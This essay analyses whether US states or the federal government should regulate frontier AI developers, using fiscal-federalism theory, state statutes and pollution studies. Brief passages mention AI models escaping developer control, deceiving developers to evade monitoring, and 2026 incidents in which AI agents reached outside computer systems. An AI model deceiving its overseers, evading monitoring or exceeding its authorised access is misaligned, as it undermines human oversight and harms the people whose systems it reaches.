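# State or federal regulation of frontier AI: what the economics of federalism implies

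## The laws in dispute and the economic question

Rules for the most advanced AI in the United States have so far come mostly from the states. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a statute on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, while Congress enacted none. As of late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Politicians and companies disagree over whether the states should keep making these rules or a single national rule should replace them. Economists have studied the general question since the 1950s as part of fiscal federalism, the theory of which level of government should do which job.

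### Who the laws cover

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three statutes apply to a company once it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Later rounds of training on the same model count toward the total. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

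Very few companies can pay for training on that scale. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a guide to the Illinois statute by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies likely to be affected. All three are headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California's governor, Newsom (2024), wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state. A California statute therefore falls largely on companies based in California, while New York and Illinois are regulating companies headquartered elsewhere. New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, so it can cover a developer that does no training there.

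The statutes also share a definition of the "catastrophic risk" they aim to prevent. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

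### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's first attempt at such a law, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to any company doing business in California and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, used 10^26 operations. It would have required safety tests and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have imposed a form of liability on developers, which Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, ties to "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that it would have set a de facto national standard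 because there was no federal law.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting to its design. He argued that a test based on size and cost would miss smaller specialized models that might prove as dangerous, and would burden large models even in trivial uses, because the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's supporters on who should regulate. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence. He also rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. Although his state had the most to lose from driving developers away, he did not claim that regulation should be left to the federal government. A veto message is a public justification, however, and may leave out other motives, including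 the industry's lobbying.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill. States that enforced their AI laws during the moratorium would have lost access to a $42 billion federal broadband program. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws collapsed during the voting.

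The 99-1 vote does not necessarily mean that senators want states to regulate frontier AI. The moratorium would have stopped state AI laws of every kind, so a senator could have voted to save the deepfake laws and still wanted Congress alone to deal with catastrophic risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state action on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles and said that the vote left room for a national framework. Rules for frontier developers are a small part of state AI legislation. A trade group estimated in November 2025 that states had introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

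In September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 kept a computing threshold, despite the veto message, but relies mainly on disclosure. According to the statute's text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must comply with its own framework, but the state sets no level of safety that the framework must meet. The developer may also change the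 framework, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

Beyond the framework, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation for disclosing them. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

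New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments met her concerns by aligning the act with California's. She signed them on March 27, 2026. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. However, it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred,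 while California allows 15 days from discovery. New York also created an office to run the scheme that can consider further reporting requirements.

Illinois followed with SB 315. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights its requirement for independent audits, which neither California nor New York imposes. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment, but not to hire an assessor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on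 the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of signing | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
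| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of running costs | Every year, with a share of running costs |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

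From January 2027, a developer with a serious incident may have to report the same facts to agencies in three states, on two timetables. The legislatures foresaw part of this problem, and each statute provides for the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. California and New York limit this substitution to incident reports. Illinois extends it to the whole act if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

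### Some terms from economics and law

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who do not pay. If a developer guards a model so well that no thief can copy it and use it to design a pathogen, everyone in the country is safer. Because the developer cannot charge them for that safety, it will tend to spend too little on security.

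An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a company releases a model and a criminal uses it to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss unless a court makes the company pay. Similarly, a spillover is a benefit or harm from one state's policy that falls on people outside that state. California's disclosure rule produces a spillover every time a developer posts its framework on a public website, because a regulator in Ohio can read it for free.

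Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress set one deadline for incident reports and barred states from setting others, it would displace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline. How much state law is displaced depends on the form of preemption. A federal floor of 72 hours would override California's longer deadline but let a state require a report within 48 hours. A federal ceiling of 72 hours would also void the 48-hour rule. The sponsors of the leading House bill began with language close to a ceiling, but by November 2026 they were rewriting it as a floor.

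### The question as economists put it

Which level of government, acting on its own incentives and information, would set the rule closest to the one that serves everyone affected?

The last part of that sentence supplies a benchmark. Let *s* be how strict a safety rule is, *B*(*s*) the harm it prevents nationwide, and *C*(*s*) its total cost nationwide, including compliance work and products that arrive late or never. The best rule, *s*\*, maximizes *B*(*s*) − *C*(*s*). If benefits and costs change smoothly, *B*′(*s*\*) = *C*′(*s*\*), so making the rule slightly stricter would add as much in costs as it prevented in harm. The benchmark is the same whether the people who gain live in Fresno or in Chicago.

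However, governments do not aim at *s*\*. A state legislature answers to its own residents and has reason to discount gains and losses in other states. Congress represents the whole country, but its members may know less about local conditions, respond to national lobbies, or fail to pass anything. Both levels also lack information, because nobody can yet estimate *B*(*s*) for a catastrophe that has not happened. The benchmark also counts only effects within the country, but the harm could spread abroad, so even a perfectly representative Congress could choose a rule too lax for the world as a whole.

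Policymakers already reason along these lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, opposes broad preemption and has proposed a state law on safety protocols and incident reports. Yet on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he favored leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keeping deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety for the states, a division based on where the harm falls. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, based his argument on the cost to companies of meeting different requirements in different states.

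Economists developed the theory of federalism to decide who should pay for schools, roads and defense. It also applies to the AI statutes, although none of them requires much public spending, because regulation also uses resources to provide a benefit. A state that wants frontier models better protected against theft could tax its residents to pay for guards and engineers at the developers, or it could order the developers to hire them. Either way, the same labor provides the same protection, and the outcome depends on who receives the benefit, who bears the cost, and whether the companies move away.

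The two methods differ in where their costs appear and who bears them. Spending appears in the state budget, and the state's own taxpayers cover most of it. The cost of a regulation appears in the accounts of private companies, which may pass it on to customers and shareholders anywhere. A legislature can therefore require a level of safety that it would not have paid for from its own revenue, or decline to pass a worthwhile rule because it would burden important local employers.

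Who has the legal power to act is a separate question. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and lawyers are now arguing over what the executive branch can do without such a statute. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" them. Courts can decide that dispute without asking whether state rules do more good than federal ones would. Congress or a state could act within its legal power and still make bad policy. Congress could replace three working state statutes with a weaker federal one, and a state could pass a law whose costs fall mostly on people who cannot vote there.

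## The decentralization theorem and its conditions

The best-known economic argument for leaving a policy to local governments is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates set out in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. It applies when people consume a public good only within the jurisdiction that provides it, and when any given level of the good costs the same whether the central or the local government provides it. Under these conditions, having each local government provide the Pareto-efficient level for its own jurisdiction is always at least as efficient as having the central government provide any one uniform level everywhere.

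A level is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one resident better off without making another worse off. For a local public good, this is the level at which the value of a little more, added up over all residents, equals its cost. Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, restated the argument and explained that the efficient level varies between places because preferences and costs differ.

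### Why one level for everyone loses

Suppose that two states each decide how thoroughly to inspect the AI software in their own public schools. A unit of inspection costs $4 million in either state. In State A, inspection is initially worth $10 million per unit to residents, and its marginal value falls by $1 million with each unit provided. State B uses more software in its classrooms, so the marginal value starts at $18 million and falls at the same rate. State A should stop at 6 units and State B at 14, where marginal value equals the $4 million cost. If a central government has to pick one level for both states, the best choice is 10 units.

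| | State A | State B | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level the state would choose | 6 units | 14 units | |
| Net benefit at that level | $18 million | $98 million | $116 million |
| Net benefit at 10 units | $10 million | $90 million | $100 million |
| Loss from the uniform level | $8 million | $8 million | $16 million |

If the states instead wanted 2 and 18 units, each would be twice as far from the uniform level, and their combined loss would be four times as large, at $64 million. The loss grows with the square of the gap because the first unit beyond what State A wants costs only slightly more than it is worth, and each further unit is worth less than the one before. If the marginal benefit falls by *b* per unit and the states' preferred levels are *d* apart, the best uniform level costs them *bd*²/4 in total. States that want nearly the same level therefore lose almost nothing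 from a uniform rule.

To prove the theorem in general, let *W*ᵢ(*s*) be the net benefit to residents of state *i* at level *s*, and let *s*ᵢ\* be the level that maximizes it. By definition, *W*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*) ≥ *W*ᵢ(*u*) for any uniform level *u*. Summing over all states shows that local choice produces at least as much net benefit as *u*, and exactly as much only if *u* is also a best level for every state. The mathematics is trivial, so the theorem's practical value depends on whether its conditions hold.

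Oates used the term "perfect correspondence" for the ideal arrangement, in which the jurisdiction that decides on a public good contains exactly the people who consume it. A town that pays for its own streetlights comes close. A smaller jurisdiction would ignore some of the people who benefit, while a larger one would give a say to people with no stake. Every state is too small for a rule on how developers train frontier models, because the rule also protects people in other states. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) recommended assigning each decision to the lowest level of government whose territory takes in both the benefits and the costs, and he meant this to cover regulation as well as spending.

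The case for state rules therefore rests on four conditions:

- Preferences or circumstances differ between states. If every state wanted the same level, local choice would gain nothing.
- The central government must provide the same level everywhere.
- Central provision saves no money.
- Nothing spills over, so a state's residents receive all the benefits of its policy and bear all the costs.

Spillovers alone can make national regulation the better choice. In *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, Banzhaf and Chupp found that a uniform national policy on US air pollution did better than separate state policies because pollution crossing state lines mattered more than differences between the states. The theorem also assumes that local governments choose what is best for their residents, which a legislature under pressure from lobbyists may not do.

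### Drinking water

Drinking water meets these conditions better than most things governments regulate. The people who drink a town's water are usually the ones who pay to treat it. *Water Works* (Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Oates's description of it as "a purely local public good". The federal government nevertheless sets national standards for it.

In *Federalism and Environmental Protection*, a Congressional Budget Office study, Dinan and Tawil (1997) estimated the effect of a proposed standard limiting a group of radioactive contaminants that can cause cancer. For households in the affected water systems, the costs would have exceeded the benefits by $38 to $774 a year. Dinan returned to the losses from uniform water standards in a 1999 paper with Maureen Cropper and Paul Portney.

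The losses were greatest in small water systems. Treatment costs far more per household in a small system than in a large one, while the health benefit per household does not depend on the system's size. In the smallest affected systems, preventing one case of cancer would have cost $480 million. Because most people get their water from large systems, a standard can pass a national cost-benefit test even if its costs exceed its benefits in small ones.

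However, the $774 figure is weaker evidence for decentralization than it may seem. Dinan and Tawil concluded that nearly all the affected systems would have done best not to treat their water for these contaminants at all, so a uniform federal decision not to require treatment would have avoided most of the loss. The costs also varied with the size of the water system, so a single standard for all of Ohio would have had the same defect as a national one. Federal law had already become somewhat less rigid by then, because amendments in 1996 let the Environmental Protection Agency allow some small systems to use cheaper treatment that falls short of the federal standard.

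Local governments may also provide too little of a local good. Keiser and colleagues matched 266 million measurements of drinking-water pollution with the health records of older Americans to study federal loans to water systems. They estimated that a system's first loan reduced the death rate among older residents by half a percent. This suggests that many towns had been spending too little on their water, even though their own residents would have gained if they had spent more. It does not show that uniform standards work, because the study tested federal funding.

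### Do states want different rules for frontier AI?

Recent polls show broadly similar support for AI regulation in the states they covered. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75 percent of Massachusetts voters supported a bill that would, among other things, require major developers to create safety frameworks. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats, wanted the US government to do more to regulate AI. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar support in two states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The pollsters asked different questions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the states.

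Democrats and Republicans differ on AI regulation, but this produces only small differences between states. In a national survey from February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought that the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). If party members held the same views everywhere, about 67 percent of partisans would think so in a state where 60 percent of partisans are Democrats, and about 63 percent would in a state where 40 percent are. The gap between these states would be less than 5 points, compared with 24 points between the parties.

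Some evidence points to larger differences. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 21,000 people across the 50 states. Residents of Missouri and Washington were the most concerned about too little oversight, while those of New York and Tennessee worried most about government overreach, according to Northeastern Global News. Neither pair fits the usual division between Republican and Democratic states. However, the sample averages about 420 people per state, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points for each, so chance could easily determine which states come out at the extremes. If the ranking is right, it raises another problem for the theorem, because state legislatures may not be following the preferences that are supposed to make local choice valuable. New York has enacted a frontier AI law despite its residents' worries about overreach,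 while Missouri and Washington are not among the three states that have done so.

Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that support for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons ranged from 69 to 84 percent across the battleground states and districts. That spread may understate disagreement about AI in general, because the organization chose questions that had drawn bipartisan support in earlier surveys (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026).

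The theorem depends on how strict people want the rules to be, which none of these polls quite measures. Two people can both support safety rules and still disagree about how strict they should be, especially once they consider the drawbacks. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that Americans were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind. People could therefore differ more on how strict a rule should be than on whether to have one.

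The three frontier AI statutes are very similar, which is another sign that states want much the same thing. The Institute for Family Studies' *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* (2026) argues that state AI laws in general reflect "a growing consensus" and do not form the "patchwork" that the Trump administration describes. If so, companies have less reason to complain about conflicting rules, but states also have a weaker case for separate ones.

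Voters' views on who should regulate AI are also mixed. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to, with the rest unsure. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that only 16 percent of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress does. These results are compatible, since many people may prefer a federal rule but want state rules in the meantime.

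### Does a federal rule have to be uniform?

In the two-state example, the central government does worse than the states because it has to choose the same level of inspection for both. If it could order 6 units for State A and 14 for State B, it would do as well as the states. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, objects that Oates assumes this constraint instead of deriving it. Oates treats a central government that gives each place the level it wants as equivalent to a federal system with a separate decision-maker for each place, so a centralized policy is uniform by definition.

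Breton treats it as a question of fact whether central governments impose uniformity, and he gives examples where they do not. Canada's federal government pursues different aims for fisheries on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. The Canada Health Act imposes some minimum standards on provincial health programs but lets the provinces differ in other respects. In France, officials called prefects carry out national policies in ways that suit local conditions.

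Oates gave practical reasons for assuming that central governments provide public services uniformly. A central agency struggles to find out what people in each place want, and even if it knew, politicians would face pressure to treat every place equally. On this view, central governments tend toward uniformity but can depart from it. The tendency is probably strong enough to matter for school inspections, because a senator would have trouble explaining why children in another state got twice as many.

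Uniformity in the training of frontier models also has a technical cause. A developer generally trains a model once and sells access to the same model in every state. If New York required tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and Ohio did not, the developer could run the tests once, and people in Ohio would share the benefit. Similarly, a developer cannot protect the only copy of an unreleased model more securely for Illinois than for Indiana. Breton accepts that some goods, such as national defense, are hard to provide at different levels in different places, and model security seems to be another. Different state rules would not give each state its own level of safety, so most of the gain from local choice would disappear. The theorem is more useful for things developers can still vary by state, such as which features they offer to children.

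Federal law could also let states vary the rules that can differ between them. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a paper on people who care about the public services others receive, finds that a national minimum with optional local additions can be more efficient than the other arrangements it considers. A federal floor for AI safety would have this form, although a state's additions would often protect the whole country.

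### What would central oversight save?

Even when states want different things, the savings from central provision can outweigh the loss from a uniform level. Suppose that anyone inspecting school software in the example must first build a testing laboratory for $20 million. With a laboratory in each state, local choice yields a net benefit of $76 million. A single national laboratory and a uniform level yield $80 million, so central provision is better even though neither state gets the level it wants. If the states wanted 2 and 18 units instead, local choice would yield $124 million, compared with $80 million under central provision. When preferences are similar, even modest savings can make central provision the better choice.

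Testing frontier models probably offers savings of this kind. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a government needs people who understand both AI and biology, and such people are scarce. The answer is the same whichever state employs them, so if California's experts have carefully tested a model, New York gains little from paying another team to repeat the work, apart from a check on errors. Dinan and Tawil make a similar argument about pollution research. Each state weighs the cost of a study against the benefits to itself, ignores the value to other states, and so does too little research. They conclude that when many states share a problem, the federal government should usually be responsible for the research.

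But one government can do the testing without writing the rules. Dinan and Tawil treat setting a standard and running the research behind it as separate tasks that different levels of government can perform. States could set their own AI rules using federal test results, if the federal government published them. Illinois's audit requirement means the state doesn't have to build a large testing staff, and other states can read the published reports for free.

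Classified information is harder for states to replace. To tell whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate, an evaluator may need to know details of weapon design that the federal government keeps secret. Intelligence agencies may also know about foreign attempts to steal models that developers have missed. A state cannot buy this knowledge. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a federal security review, according to the Miami Herald. A state could ask developers whether they had taken part, but it would struggle to conduct an equivalent review. The federal advantage is largest for weapons and espionage, and smaller for checking whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, which is much of what the state laws require.

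Combining the states' incident reports would probably save only a modest amount, even if Massachusetts becomes the fourth state to require them. As long as the states' definitions of an incident match, a developer's lawyers can send each agency much the same account, and a large developer can easily afford the extra copies. But the fees that New York and Illinois charge will pay for two sets of officials doing similar work. Costs could rise considerably if states began to demand different tests or define incidents differently.

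### AI in schools, in hiring and in training

The theorem applies much better to some state AI rules than to others. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were scrutinizing how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

A state's rules for its own agencies and schools come closest to perfect correspondence. Government Technology (2025) describes a Texas bill on transparency in the government's use of AI and a Louisiana resolution on AI training for staff in state education agencies. If Louisiana trains its staff badly, its pupils and taxpayers bear most of the consequences. Its officials also know more than Congress does about what their schools need, and another state can make a different choice without interfering with Louisiana's. A single national training program might save some money on materials, but it would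 have to suit school systems with very different budgets and software.

Rules on hiring fit the theorem's conditions less well. A state that limits the use of AI to screen job applicants mainly protects people who want to work there, and states may reasonably disagree about how to balance fairness to applicants against costs to employers. But many employers recruit in several states, and vendors sell screening software nationally. Employers can use different procedures in different states, at some expense, so a state can still choose a level of protection that applies mostly to its own labor market.

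A rule on how a developer trains a frontier model meets few of the theorem's conditions. Residents of different states seem to want fairly similar protection, though the polls are little evidence of how strict they want it to be. The model is the same everywhere, so a state cannot easily choose a separate level of safety for its residents. Repeating expert tests in every state would waste money. A state's rule also protects people outside that state.

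However, this does not prove that Congress should make the rule, because the theorem only gives conditions under which local choice is sure to do at least as well as a uniform central policy. When those conditions fail, either level of government might do better. If states want much the same thing, a uniform federal rule sacrifices little, but so do three similar state statutes. The choice then depends more on whether central testing saves enough to matter and on how much each legislature neglects benefits and costs to people in other states.

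## Harm that crosses state lines

A state legislature that weighs the cost of a frontier AI rule only against the safety of its own residents will choose a weaker rule than the country needs. The size of the gap depends on the state's benefit share, the fraction of the rule's nationwide benefit that falls inside the state.

### The benefit share and the size of the loss

Suppose that a rule of strictness *s* costs *cs*²/2 in total, and that each unit of strictness prevents harm worth *B* across the country. The marginal cost is *cs*, so each unit costs more than the one before. The country's net gain, *Bs* − *cs*²/2, is largest at *s*\* = *B*/*c*, where it equals *B*²/2*c*.

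Now let one state choose the rule. Its residents receive a share *a* of the benefit and, to keep the example simple, bear the whole cost. The legislature maximizes *aBs* − *cs*²/2, so it chooses *s* = *aB*/*c*. At that level the country's net gain is

(*B*²/2*c*)(2*a* − *a*²) = (*B*²/2*c*)[1 − (1 − *a*)²].

The country therefore forgoes a fraction (1 − *a*)² of the gain it could have had.

California has about 12 percent of the US population. If harm from frontier AI fell evenly on Americans, California's benefit share would be 0.12, and the country would lose 0.88², or about 77 percent, of the possible net gain. If *B* is $100 million and *c* is $10 million, the best rule is 10 units strict and yields a net gain of $500 million. California stops at 1.2 units, where the rule costs $7.2 million and prevents $120 million of harm, $14.4 million of it in California. The country gains $112.8 million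 and misses out on the other $387.2 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *B* or *c* for any AI rule.

| Who chooses the rule | Benefit share, by population | Strictness, relative to the best rule | Attainable gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | about 4% | 4% | 92% |
| New York | about 6% | 6% | 88% |
| California | about 12% | 12% | 77% |
| The three states jointly | about 22% | 22% | 61% |
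| A state with half the population | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A state rule that is much too weak still leaves the country better off than no rule. California's rule is 12 percent as strict as the best rule, but it produces 23 percent of the attainable gain because the first units of safety cost the least.

The table also ranks the three states in the wrong order. It predicts the weakest law for Illinois, which has the smallest population, but Illinois is the only one of the three that requires independent audits. The error probably comes from assuming that a state bears the whole cost of its law, because an audit of a company in San Francisco costs people in Illinois very little. The benefit-share model fits California best, since many of the people who would pay for a strict rule live there.

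### Where the harm would fall

Population is a crude guide to the benefit share. An engineered pathogen might do the most damage in large, well-connected cities, which would raise California's share. A cyberattack on a power grid might affect only a region outside California, which would lower it. Errors of this size would not change the result much, since even a benefit share of 20 percent would mean a loss of 64 percent.

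In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, reached computer systems outside the companies that developed them. One belonged to Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for users around the world. Another was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Those at risk were Hugging Face and its users in the first case, and Australian patients and taxpayers in the second. A California legislature that counted only losses to Californians would have given some weight to Hugging Face's users in the state and almost none to the Medicare portal. Congress would have counted every American user of Hugging Face but would have had no more reason than California to count the Australians.

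These incidents show that an agent can reach any connected machine, however far it is from the developer. They provide little evidence about the benefit share for a catastrophe, because a handful of computer intrusions is no guide to where a pathogen would spread.

Omaar argues in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* that only federal law can manage catastrophic risk, because state regulators cannot compel developers beyond their borders or govern how people elsewhere use a system built in the state. The first claim is too strong, since a state can set conditions for companies that do business there, as New York has done. Omaar is right that California cannot police a criminal in Ohio, but if a developer removes a capability before release, that criminal cannot use it either. The greater problem is that California has little reason to pay to protect people in Ohio.

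### Sulfur dioxide from power plants

Air pollution poses the same problem, and in that case economists can measure the benefit shares. Banzhaf and Chupp simulated three ways of controlling sulfur dioxide from US power plants. The gas turns into fine particles and causes illness and early deaths downwind. Each policy puts a price on every ton of pollution, for example through a tax. Under the ideal policy, the price in each state equals the total harm a ton released there does across the country. Under state policies, each state charges only for the harm inside its borders. Under the uniform policy, the federal government counts all the harm but must charge the same price everywhere.

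To estimate costs, the two economists used a simulation of the US electricity market called Haiku. They raised the tax on sulfur dioxide in steps from $500 to $6,500 a ton and recorded how much pollution the power plants in each of 45 states removed at each step. To estimate benefits, they used a second simulation that tracks pollution from state to state, calculates the resulting deaths and illnesses, and gives them a dollar value.

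The welfare that a policy loses depends on how wrong its prices are and how strongly power plants respond to prices. Let *N*ᵢ be the nationwide benefit of removing one more ton in state *i*, and *L*ᵢ the part of that benefit that stays in the state. Let *t* be the uniform price, and *r*ᵢ the number of extra tons that plants in state *i* remove when the price rises by a dollar. Compared with the ideal policy, the losses are approximately:

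- State policies: ½ Σ *r*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ − *L*ᵢ)²
- Uniform policy: ½ Σ *r*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ − *t*)²

The loss grows with the square of the error, as in the school-inspection example. The benefit-share model is a special case of the first formula, with *N* = *B*, *L* = *aB* and *r* = 1/*c*.

State policies are inefficient only if some of the harm crosses state lines, and a uniform policy is inefficient only if the harm from a ton depends on where a plant releases it. Both are true of sulfur dioxide. On average, only 16 percent of the benefit of removing a ton stayed in the state that removed it. The right price ranged from $1,091 a ton in Maine to $6,199 in California, so the best uniform price, $3,912, was more than three and a half times the right price for Maine.

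| Policy | Net benefit per year | Loss relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal price in each state | $59.7 billion | |
| Each state sets its own price | $40.9 billion | 31.5% |
| Best uniform price | $59.6 billion | 0.2% |

For nitrogen oxides, the other pollutant in the study, state policies lost 76.2 percent of the attainable benefit and the uniform policy lost 2.3 percent.

Eight western states, plus West Virginia and Alabama, had larger welfare gains when every state set its own price, because the uniform price made their plants remove too much pollution. The other 35 states did better under the uniform price.

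### Why the shape of the cost curve matters

The uniform price was wrong by $1,092 a ton on average, and the states' own prices by $2,592. The states' policies lost more than 150 times as much as the uniform price, although an error 2.4 times as large should cause only about six times the loss if plants respond equally to prices under both policies.

Much of the difference comes from the cost of removing pollution. In the simulation, the first tons were cheap to remove, but the marginal cost curve became almost vertical for the last ones. A state that charges too little leaves its plants on the flat part of the curve, where they would have removed many more tons at a slightly higher price. The uniform price was high enough to put most plants on the steep part. They had already removed nearly everything they could, so raising or lowering the price had little effect on pollution.

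The same curve explains why the states did better than their small benefit shares suggest. For a share of 16 percent, the benefit-share model predicts a loss of about 71 percent, but the simulated loss was less than half that. It was smaller because low prices were enough to achieve the cheap reductions, and because the largest polluters tended to keep more of the benefit at home. Acting only in their own interest, the states together removed 58 percent as much pollution as would have been ideal.

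Banzhaf and Chupp used this pattern to derive what they call the centralization theorem. It says that the best uniform policy is expected to beat state policies if the squared pricing errors are equally large under both, if costs, benefits and spillovers are uncorrelated across states, and if marginal costs are convex, meaning that they rise faster and faster. States then always err on the low side, where mistakes are expensive, while the federal government errs in both directions. The published version, *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities* (Banzhaf and Chupp 2012), adds that state policies have the advantage if marginal costs are concave, meaning that they rise more and more slowly.

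### From power plants to frontier models

In one respect, the case for a uniform rule is stronger for AI than for sulfur dioxide. A ton of sulfur dioxide does far more harm upwind of a city than upwind of the ocean, but a stolen frontier model is equally dangerous whether the thief took it from a server in California or Texas. In the formula for the uniform policy, *N*ᵢ would be nearly the same in every state, so the loss from ignoring geography would be close to zero. Some models are more dangerous than others, but a national rule can account for that as easily as a state rule can.

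California kept 80 percent of the benefit of removing its own sulfur dioxide, the highest share of any state, because the pollution fell mostly on its own large population and the states downwind were sparsely populated. On its own, it would have removed 99.9 percent of the ideal amount. The harm from a frontier model is not confined to the state in this way, so California has much less reason to control its AI companies properly than it has to control its power plants.

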